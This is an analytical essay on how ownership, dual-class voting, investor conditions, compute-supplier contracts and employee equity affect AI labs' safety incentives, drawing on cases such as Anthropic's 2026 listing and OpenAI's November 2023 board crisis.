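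Banks with a powerful large shareholder tended to have lower safety scores. A manager whose job and reputation depend on one bank may prefer to avoid risk, while a shareholder with other investments can tolerate more of it. Deposit insurance, under which a government repays savers if a bank fails, was associated with more risk only at banks with a large owner able to take advantage of it.

These are correlations, and owners who like risk may buy into banks that are already risky. Later researchers who added small banks to such a sample found only weak evidence of the pattern, and only among large banks, which governments are most likely to rescue.

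### Why the profit motive cuts both ways

Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Society wants the precaution. An owner who cares only about money wants it if

share of the harm that the owner pays for × $5 million > $1 million

so he needs to bear more than a fifth of the harm, through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or lost production.

Now suppose the previous managers were neither greedy nor very attentive. In a factory where the company pays for 40 per cent of the harm, they may have overlooked a precaution that would have paid for itself. A new owner keen on profit will find and adopt it, and injuries will fall. In a nursing home that pays for 5 per cent, the old managers may have kept extra staff out of habit or decency, and the same new owner will dismiss them. A stronger profit motive makes a company respond more closely to what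 harm costs it, which can make safety better or worse.

The cases fit this explanation fairly well:

| | Does the harm cost the owner much? | Can buyers judge the danger? | What can regulators do? | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace injuries, private equity | Yes, in fines, lawsuits and lost work | Rarely | Inspect and fine | Fewer injuries |
| Nursing homes, private equity | Little | Poorly | Set standards and publish ratings | More deaths |
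| Greenhouse gases, private equity | Almost nothing | Rarely | Measure emissions, limit some | Same as listed companies |
| Reactors, independent power companies | Yes, if the reactor has to stop | No | Shut the plant | No worse, perhaps safer |
| Banks, large shareholders | Only up to the value of their shares | Insured savers have little reason to try | Set capital rules | More risk in large banks |

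Buyers of electricity couldn't judge a reactor's safety any better than families could judge a nursing home's, but a regulator could stop the reactor from earning money. Nursing homes also had to meet government standards, so regulation alone wasn't enough. It worked when breaking the rules cost more than following them. Chen and Wittry (2026) describe the opposite situation, in which companies have wide freedom because outsiders can't easily observe or regulate what they do. Their example is drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively and caused social costs far above what they would have to pay in court.

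These five cases differ in too many ways to prove the explanation, and anyone who already knows the results can arrange a table like this to fit it. The explanation is more useful for making predictions.

### What to expect of AI labs

If the explanation is right, a lab whose owners care more about profit should get better at preventing some harms and no better, or worse, at preventing others. If a model deletes a customer's files or leaks the customer's secrets, the lab will lose business within days, so profit-minded owners should want such failures fixed, perhaps more urgently than an idealistic founder would.

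Commercial owners have less reason to pay for precautions against a model that helps a stranger make a weapon or breaks into another company's computers. The victims aren't customers, they may never learn which model was responsible, and the damage could exceed everything the lab owns. In this respect, a lab is more like a nursing home or a bank than a factory. The prediction would be wrong if labs with more commercial owners spent more on these precautions without any new law or liability.

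Governments could make the second kind of harm more like the first. The US order that suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a lab can lose sales overnight, much as a reactor's owner can. But the threat of a shutdown makes owners careful only if they can tell what conduct would cause one. A reactor's owner knows what inspectors look for. If a lab can't predict what would get a model suspended, it may spend money on lobbying instead of testing.

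A model also has a much shorter working life than a reactor. A lab that plans to replace a model in a few months has little future income from that model to protect, like Hausman's plant owner who expects to close. An accident could still hurt the lab's reputation and its income from later models, but only if people connect the accident with the lab.

The evidence suggests that listing on a stock exchange has a similarly mixed effect. A listed lab must disclose more, and financial reporters and analysts follow it closely, which should discourage incidents that would make the news. The improvement may be smaller than at an ordinary manufacturer, because journalists already watched the big labs before any of them listed. Scrutiny does much less to stop a lab from quietly shortening tests, which is where pressure from traders would do the most damage. A listed lab could therefore have fewer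 embarrassing incidents and still take bigger risks with its most powerful models.

Debt is another warning sign in these industries. Injuries seemed to fall less when a private equity fund had borrowed more to buy the company, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the purchases. In nursing homes, the fall in quality came from the homes with larger debts. A lab that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power is in a similar position even if it has borrowed nothing, because it must pay even if it delays a release.

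### Founders whom nobody can outvote

These predictions assume owners who mostly want money and can make the company pursue it. Dual-class shares can make that assumption false. At Fernhill, the invented company where each founder's share carried ten votes and the cloud supplier's shares carried none, the founders held 93 per cent of the votes but a claim to only 45 per cent of the profits. Such founders have little to fear from hostile bidders or impatient traders.

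They also bear only part of the financial cost of their decisions. If a delay costs Fernhill $2 billion, founders with 45 per cent of the profits lose $900 million. If they later sell most of their shares but keep enough ten-vote shares to stay in control, their claim to the profits might fall to 10 per cent, and the same delay would cost them $200 million. They would then lose less money by being cautious, but also by doing anything else they wanted at the company's expense, such as rushing a release to avoid coming second and destroying $2 billion of value.

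Economists usually worry about the second possibility. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed US companies that listed between 1980 and 2015. At listing, investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar companies with one vote per share, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years. As the companies aged, the gap between the controllers' share of the votes and their share of the equity tended to widen, as it did at Fernhill.

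Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found much the same in *Sticking Around Too Long?* Young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as their single-class counterparts, but older ones had lower profit margins, innovated less and had less productive workers. A founder's vision may be worth protecting at first but become a liability when the business changes and nobody can remove the founder. It is hard to be sure, because founders who want to keep control for decades probably differ from those who give it up, and so do their companies.

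Both studies judged companies mainly by their value to shareholders and their performance, and neither measured safety. By that standard, a founder who gave up $2 billion to protect the public would look like a bad founder. The fading advantage is a reason for investors to be wary of permanent founder control, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the public should be.

Controlling owners have put other things ahead of profit, as Henry Ford and the owners of craigslist did. But Ford wanted to make more and cheaper cars, and an AI founder who similarly wanted to spread the benefits of his product as widely and quickly as possible might ignore his investors to go faster.

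For that reason, the average record of dual-class companies is a poor guide to how any particular lab will behave. An outsider can guess roughly what a company will do when many shareholders can press it for profit, but predicting what one person with voting control will do requires knowing how dangerous he thinks the technology is and how much he wants to win. Founders can also change their minds, or leave their shares to heirs who don't share their fears. Some companies have a sunset clause, which turns a founder's shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years or when the founder leaves. At a lab whose founder is the main source of its caution, such a clause would let other shareholders override that caution.

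## Who owns the AI labs, and how can owners press for speed or caution?

At many frontier labs, founders can outvote all other owners. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company Alphabet, and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. Anthropic's seven co-founders joined them when the company listed in November 2026. Other owners of these companies can't make a lab speed up or slow down by voting, but they can put pressure on it through money, computing power and contracts.

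| Lab | Date of figures | Main owners' share of equity | Votes | Listed or private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, co-founders about 12.6% together | Co-founders' special share: 50.1% on general matters | Listed |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, other investors and staff about 47% | The foundation appoints the directors | Private |
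| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Alphabet 100%; Page and Brin own roughly a tenth of Alphabet | Page and Brin: about 51% at Alphabet | Part of a listed company |
| Meta | 2025 | Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg: about 61% | Listed |
| xAI | Before its February 2026 merger with SpaceX | Musk about 42% of SpaceX | Musk: about 79% at SpaceX | Part of SpaceX, which listed in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Early 2025 | Founder Liang Wenfeng about 84% | Not published | Private |
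| Mistral | September 2025 | The chip-equipment maker ASML about 11%; founders and other investors hold the rest | Not published | Private |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Both stakes will have fallen slightly because the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion at a price that valued the existing company at $730 billion. Once they have paid in full, each earlier holding shrinks to 730 ÷ 840, or 87 per cent, of its former size. Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 per cent to about 23.5 per cent if nothing else changes.

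### Votes that outsiders can't win

Issuing more shares can't dilute the 50.1 per cent of votes that Anthropic's co-founders hold through their Class F share. They also own about 240 million ordinary Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, or 1.68 billion between the seven of them. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts 7.73 billion Class A shares after the flotation, and together these carry the other 49.9 per cent. The co-founders' ordinary shares therefore add

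(1.68 ÷ 7.73) × 49.9% = 10.8%

and bring their total to about 61 per cent, the same as Zuckerberg's at Meta. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. If they all do, the total falls to about 52 per cent, which still wins every general vote. The filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Outside shareholders would have the most influence, however, when the co-founders were divided, perhaps over how cautious to be. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three co-founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, shareholders would be voting on matters such as mergers and a minority of the board seats, not on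 whether to release a model.

A parent company that owns all of a lab can press for speed or caution without winning a shareholder vote. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. That decision left Google with final authority over safety at DeepMind, but it doesn't show that Google rushed any particular model.

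### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed US company can put their own proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, though the results are usually advisory. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, and won about 17 per cent of the votes at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet. A similar proposal at Microsoft had won about 21 per cent in December 2023. At Apple, where each share has one vote, a labour federation's 2024 proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5 per cent.

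Meta's shareholders look less interested than Apple's, but most of the difference comes from Zuckerberg's votes. If a founder votes all his shares against a proposal, then

support among other shareholders ≥ total support ÷ (1 − founder's share of the votes)

That gives 17 ÷ 39, or about 44 per cent, at Meta and 18 ÷ 49, or about 37 per cent, at Alphabet. The true figures are higher if some other shareholders didn't vote, because the founders then cast a larger share of the votes counted. Outside support was therefore about as strong at the two founder-controlled companies as at Apple. It couldn't have changed the result at Meta, where the other shareholders would have lost even if they had all voted together.

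These votes suggest that many large investors want to know more about AI risks. That fits Condon's argument about diversified owners, although some investors may have worried about Meta's reputation instead. But a report costs the company very little, and an investor who votes for one might not vote for a delay that costs $2 billion. Even when a proposal loses, managers may respond to avoid annoying a third of their outside shareholders, but they can do so by publishing more and changing nothing else.

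### Money that arrives in stages

An investor that pays in instalments can attach conditions to the later ones. The Japanese company SoftBank did this in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, starting with $10 billion. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. Investors in OpenAI's previous round, in October 2024, could ask for their $6.6 billion back if the company did not restructure within two years.

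The conditions gave OpenAI's leaders a strong reason to finish the restructuring, which replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. But in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. SoftBank still kept funding the company, OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. The episode shows that investors pressed OpenAI to change its legal structure. Any effect on how carefully OpenAI handled its models has to be inferred from the change in incentives, and that inference is uncertain because a cap on returns can discourage safety spending as well as encourage it.

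The conditions on newer investments often concern growth. In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest when certain conditions were met. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached set milestones. Under an agreement like AMD's, a lab that postpones a data centre delays the next payment it receives. Testing a finished model for two more months need not delay that payment, so the incentive mainly discourages a general slowdown.

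An investor could just as easily make a payment depend on safety. For example, it might hold back $1 billion until outside evaluators had finished examining a model. The lab would lose money by hurrying the evaluators. This would work best if the investor didn't also gain from an early release, but many of the companies that can afford to invest billions in a lab do.

Investors can have influence even without written conditions on safety, because a chief executive who expects to need more money later may hesitate to annoy them. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei explained why the company would seek money from Gulf states after earlier reluctance, and acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such investors soft power.

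### Suppliers that also own shares

Supplying a lab's computing power gives an investor another source of influence. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Using information the commission had ordered the companies to provide, the staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue in some cases, and various rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could also see confidential technical and business information.

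The staff were worried about competition and warned that the agreements could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers and harder for rival developers to obtain computing power. They weren't investigating whether any partner had hurried a release, so the report is evidence that cloud companies had the means to press a lab, but not that they used them to hurry a release.

Weiss describes how such pressure could sway even directors who care only about the public. Suppose a cloud company threatens to stop supplying a lab unless it releases a model. The directors think the release is somewhat risky, but they also think a less careful rival will take the lab's place if it collapses. They may then give in for the public's sake, even if the threat is only implied.

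How much a supplier of computing power would want a faster release depends on its contracts with the lab. Suppose a supplier owns 1 per cent of a lab and makes 30 cents of profit on every dollar of computing power it sells. If a delay lowers the lab's value by $2 billion, the supplier loses $20 million as a shareholder. If the lab also cancels $5 billion of orders, the supplier loses $1.5 billion of profit, which is 75 times as much. But if the lab has committed to pay for the computing power whether or not it uses it, the supplier has little reason to object to a short delay, because the lab bears nearly the whole cost.

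Anthropic is closer to the second case. It orders capacity well before it expects to use it, Zinner writes, and has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its suppliers can probably tolerate a six-week pause, but they would have much more reason to resist a slowdown lasting years, which would threaten their future orders.

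Broadcom has unusually many ties to Anthropic. It supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay to use it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Contracts with such suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press the company, so the pressure is still an inference.

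Several big investors now have stakes in competing labs. Google owns DeepMind and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In theory, this weakens the incentive to race. If Google DeepMind delayed a model and Anthropic gained $1 billion in value from the customers who switched, Google would recover $134 million through its Anthropic shares. That is too little to change many decisions. Larger stakes would weaken the incentive further, but would also give competition authorities more reason to object.

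### When an investor has the model too

In the clearest documented case of a strategic investor bypassing a safety check, Microsoft tested a version of Bing that used an early GPT-4 model without review by the joint board that it and OpenAI had set up to review important releases. The test took place in India in late 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Kevin Roose reported it in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first disputed the account and then confirmed it.

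Microsoft could run its test without persuading OpenAI's directors to release anything, because its investment had come with access to the models. The test was small and there is no sign that it hurt anyone, but it shows that outsiders who look only at votes can misjudge who controls a release. When a partner can put a lab's model into its own products, the lab's decision to wait restrains the partner only if the contract requires the partner to wait too and the partner complies.

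### Contracts that tie the board's hands

A contract can also give an investor a say over decisions that directors would otherwise make alone. OpenAI couldn't complete its 2025 restructuring without Microsoft's agreement, so the two companies spent months negotiating. In October Microsoft accepted a stake of about 27 per cent, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing power, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers.

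The same agreement changed what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights did not extend to technology beyond that point. The board could therefore have withheld OpenAI's most powerful system from Microsoft, its largest commercial partner. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

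There are reasonable arguments for the change. A board that alone decides when a partner's rights end might declare AGI to escape a bad deal. OpenAI also said that Microsoft's rights to the later models would come with safety guardrails. But the change took an important power away from directors who were supposed to put the mission first. That loss is documented and concerns safety more directly than SoftBank's condition does. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how OpenAI's board would have used the power.

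### Anthropic's new shareholders

Anthropic had many large financial investors before it went public. The investment firm ICONIQ led the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025, with the fund manager Fidelity and the venture firm Lightspeed as co-leads. Baillie Gifford, funds affiliated with BlackRock, the Singaporean state investor GIC and the trading firm Jane Street also took part. Some of these investors are known for holding shares for years, and some trade quickly, so going public didn't suddenly replace patient owners with impatient ones.

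In the flotation, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares make up roughly 8.4 per cent of the company and about 15 per cent of Class A, so they carry only around 7 per cent of the general vote. Seven companies privately bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven sell things that AI labs or their suppliers need.

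Nonvoting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner, such as a strategic partner, sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. These sales can't endanger the co-founders' majority, but over time they could give purely financial investors more of the remaining votes.

Most existing shareholders could not sell immediately. Lock-up agreements stop them from selling for a time, so that they don't flood the market. MarketWatch gives the schedule:

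| When holders may sell | Additional shares |
| --- | --- |
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

More shares become free to sell after each later earnings report, until no holder is restricted. The 303 million shares due on December 15 were worth about $25 billion at the offering price. People who plan to sell on a known date have a strong interest in the share price on that date, much like the chief executives who invested less when their shares vested. If Anthropic's employees and early investors behave the same way, they will want good news before each of these dates and be less keen on announcements of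 delays.

Amodei announced the six-week training delay on November 30, about two weeks before the December date, so the schedule evidently didn't stop him. That is mildly reassuring, but six weeks may be too short to frighten investors, and the co-founders' votes protect him from those who did mind.

The flotation also weakened one source of pressure. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, by Zinner's account, and Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it already had about $131 billion. The commitments due over the following year come to much less. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a lab's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before each launch. Ninety days of Anthropic's commitments average about $17 billion:

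$70.7 billion × 90 ÷ 365 = $17.4 billion

Anthropic could pay that from the money it has raised, without counting income from the models it already sells. For now, it can't honestly say that investors would cut off its money if it waited three months. The larger commitments in later years depend on continued growth, so the pressure could return.

Some of the new cash also replaced money that Anthropic would have received only if it met certain conditions. Google's purchase brought in about $10 billion and halved the conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from Google, from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards its own $5 billion commitment. Anthropic received this total of about $12.5 billion without waiting for milestones, so neither company can now influence it by withholding that money.

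### What Anthropic told buyers about profit

Anthropic warned people who bought its shares that it might put other things ahead of profit, so investors who later complain about a delayed release will find it hard to claim they weren't told. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's balancing duty as a PBC. Sharma reports that the filing also says safety assessments may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use.

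Beyond ordinary business risks, the filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Shavell's remedy of compulsory insurance would face this difficulty.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or avoid buying its products. Amazon and Google were already major shareholders when Anthropic refused, so having large commercial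 owners didn't prevent the company from keeping a restriction that lost it business.

None of this seems to have put buyers off. The amended filing estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold at $83. Buyers may have thought that the mission was worth supporting, that caution would help profits in the long run, or that Anthropic would never give up enough money to matter. The price is consistent with all three explanations.

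A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to be more careful would have trouble enforcing the mission. Sharma explains that outside investors can sue to enforce the agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and stay above that level throughout the case. The trustees' shares and the co-founders' Class F share don't count towards the total. Ten per cent of the Class A shares alone would be 773 million shares, worth about $64 billion at the offering price. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would be little help. Delaware requires only $2 million of shares to sue a listed PBC's directors, though that is a different kind of claim.

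In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that a publicly listed Anthropic would have to answer many more questions from investors, and that this could be as powerful as the special features of its structure. That seems plausible for incidents investors can hear about. But investors may also use the answers to press for speed, since a company that reports quarterly results will have to explain any fall in sales from a delay.

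Google's history is a reason not to rely on a prospectus alone. Its 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil", as Ortutay notes, but the motto wasn't legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's mission has more legal force because it is in the company's charter, though the directors still decide how much profit to give up for it.

### Investors who wanted more caution

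Some people have invested in AI labs because they feared the technology. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round. Both had spent years funding research on the dangers of advanced AI.

Such investors can help in at least two ways. They can support founders who take the dangers seriously when ordinary investors might insist on a quick product. They can also take up room in a funding round that would otherwise go to someone who cared only about returns. Anthropic's early backers may have shaped who got to build the company, but they could not have paid for the computing power it needed later. Its 2021 round was about a thousandth of the $119.5 billion that buyers paid for its shares in November 2026.

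Tallinn has been ambivalent about the results. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that creating another lab also amounted to proliferation. After OpenAI's crisis that November, he said that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary governance schemes to work as intended. He had a financial reason to praise Anthropic and nothing obvious to gain by expressing these doubts, so they are more convincing than a claim of success would be.

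Moskovitz's money also paid for a more direct attempt at influence, this time at OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that he and his wife Cari Tuna fund, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so the donation brought no shares, but Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it mainly hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, which it considered more important than the extra research the grant would fund.

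Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after about four years in the seat the grant had bought. By then OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the size of the grant, and agreed to use Microsoft's cloud. Open Philanthropy's stated aims show what it wanted from the seat, but they aren't evidence that Karnofsky changed any release.

Safety-minded investors can also be replaced by less safety-minded ones for reasons unrelated to AI, as happened at Anthropic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then a prominent funder of AI safety work, bought about 8 per cent of Anthropic in non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in 2022 because of Bankman-Fried's fraud, and in 2024 its bankruptcy managers sold the stake to the highest suitable bidders. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

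*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since split acrimoniously from the safety movement that helped create it. People who object to Anthropic's direction can sell their shares or criticise it in public, but they can't vote the co-founders out. If the early backers had demanded lasting rights in 2021, such as a veto over weakening the lab's safety commitments, they might have more influence now, but the founders and every later investor would have had to accept those terms.

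## Do employees make a lab more cautious?

A lab can't train or run a model without its engineers, so employees who act together can put more pressure on its leaders than most shareholders can. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive, and the board gave in. The staff were not asking for slower releases, however. Employees who have asked AI companies for restraint have had more visible success over military work and their own contracts than over models.

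### Five days in November 2023

At the start of Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner were outsiders who held no OpenAI equity. Around noon, Altman learned on a video call that Sutskever and the three outsiders had fired him. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Chief technology officer Mira Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

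*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's business arm, had only a few minutes' warning that the board was firing Altman. By Saturday, Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers were pressing the board to take him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duties, but it was bound to alarm people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

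Employees were about to have a chance to turn those savings into cash, because Thrive was preparing to buy shares from them. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, compared with $29 billion in an earlier sale that year, so shares worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for almost $3 million. The firing put the purchase in doubt.

On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board did not reinstate him, and replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, with colleagues from OpenAI. The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed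 in court.

On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Eventually 745 signed, or 97 per cent. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

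The board gave way late on Tuesday, California time. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Thrive completed its purchase of employees' shares in February 2024.

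### Was safety the reason?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024). They concluded that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024) or the pace of development. They blamed a loss of trust. According to OpenAI's summary, they also found that the old board had the authority to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary says they found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

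That conclusion is less persuasive because OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and because the directors responsible for the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

More evidence emerged in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He owned a rival lab, and his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look bad, but the former directors testified under oath.

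Toner said there was no single cause. She described a pattern of behaviour by Altman related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also testified that the board had not been mainly worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report reposted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She added that Altman's relationships with investors had made the board's concerns worse.

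McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. She accused him of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before its launch. Murati, who had signed the letter calling for his return, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

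For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he thought such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence. Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

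The court dismissed Musk's claims without ruling on their merits. The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The review and the testimony disagree less than they seem to. None of these witnesses described a dangerous model that Altman wanted to release over the board's objections. But a board can't supervise safety if it can't believe what the chief executive says about safety reviews, even if every model turns out to be harmless. Safety therefore probably contributed to the loss of trust without being the immediate cause of the firing, though how much it contributed is still disputed. Fried and Reiter think worries about Altman's haste played a part, but they allow that the directors may simply have disliked him.

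### Did employees' shares bring Altman back?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the 2025 chapter about "superstakeholders", offers an explanation for the staff revolt. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't afford to pay scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power entirely in cash, so they gave both groups a claim on future profits. Both then wanted much the same thing as shareholders, and had far more power because the labs couldn't operate without them.

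Ordinary employees have a reason to dislike risk, since they lose their jobs if the company fails. According to the chapter, this hardly restrains AI engineers, because they can easily find other work. Their shares give them a large reward if a gamble succeeds, and they may lose little besides those shares if it fails. Microsoft was in a similar position as both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier. Altman had once acknowledged that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers.

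The timing of the share sale supports this account. Investors were pulling out of the purchase and considering whether OpenAI's equity was now worth nothing. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave credible, because employees could carry it out without losing their salaries.

However, the chapter describes its account of OpenAI as speculation, and several other motives would have produced the same letter. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher there, testified that she supported Altman's return because she thought it was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart and being absorbed into Microsoft. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing. An explanation based on money also fits him poorly, because he had helped start the attempt to remove Altman even though he had a large financial stake, worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

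The board also gave employees little reason to trust it. It accused their chief executive of dishonesty without saying what he had lied about, then appointed two replacements in three days. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Some employees were loyal to Altman. Others may have signed because their colleagues had, or because they feared repercussions if he returned and they hadn't signed.

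Nearly everybody signed, not just employees with large stakes, so researchers can't separate these motives by counting signatures. They would need to know what the 25 who didn't sign had in common, and nobody has published that. Money probably made the revolt larger and faster, but there is no good evidence that it would have failed without the share sale.

The revolt is also a poor guide to how employees would react to a delayed release. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $3 million. She would lose all of it if the company collapsed, but only $60,000 if a two-month delay lowered the company's value by 2 per cent, and she may accept that loss to avoid a disaster. The superstakeholder argument is therefore strongest when a board threatens the company's survival, and weaker for an ordinary safety decision.

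### Paying employees for safety

The chapter's main remedy is to make some of employees' shares depend on safety. Suppose an engineer will receive 1,000 shares in three years, but only 500 if the lab has a serious accident. The shares are worth $100 each, and releasing a model early would raise them to $105. If a delay would remove the extra risk of an accident, she does better financially from the delay when

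extra chance of an accident × 500 × $105 > 1,000 × $5

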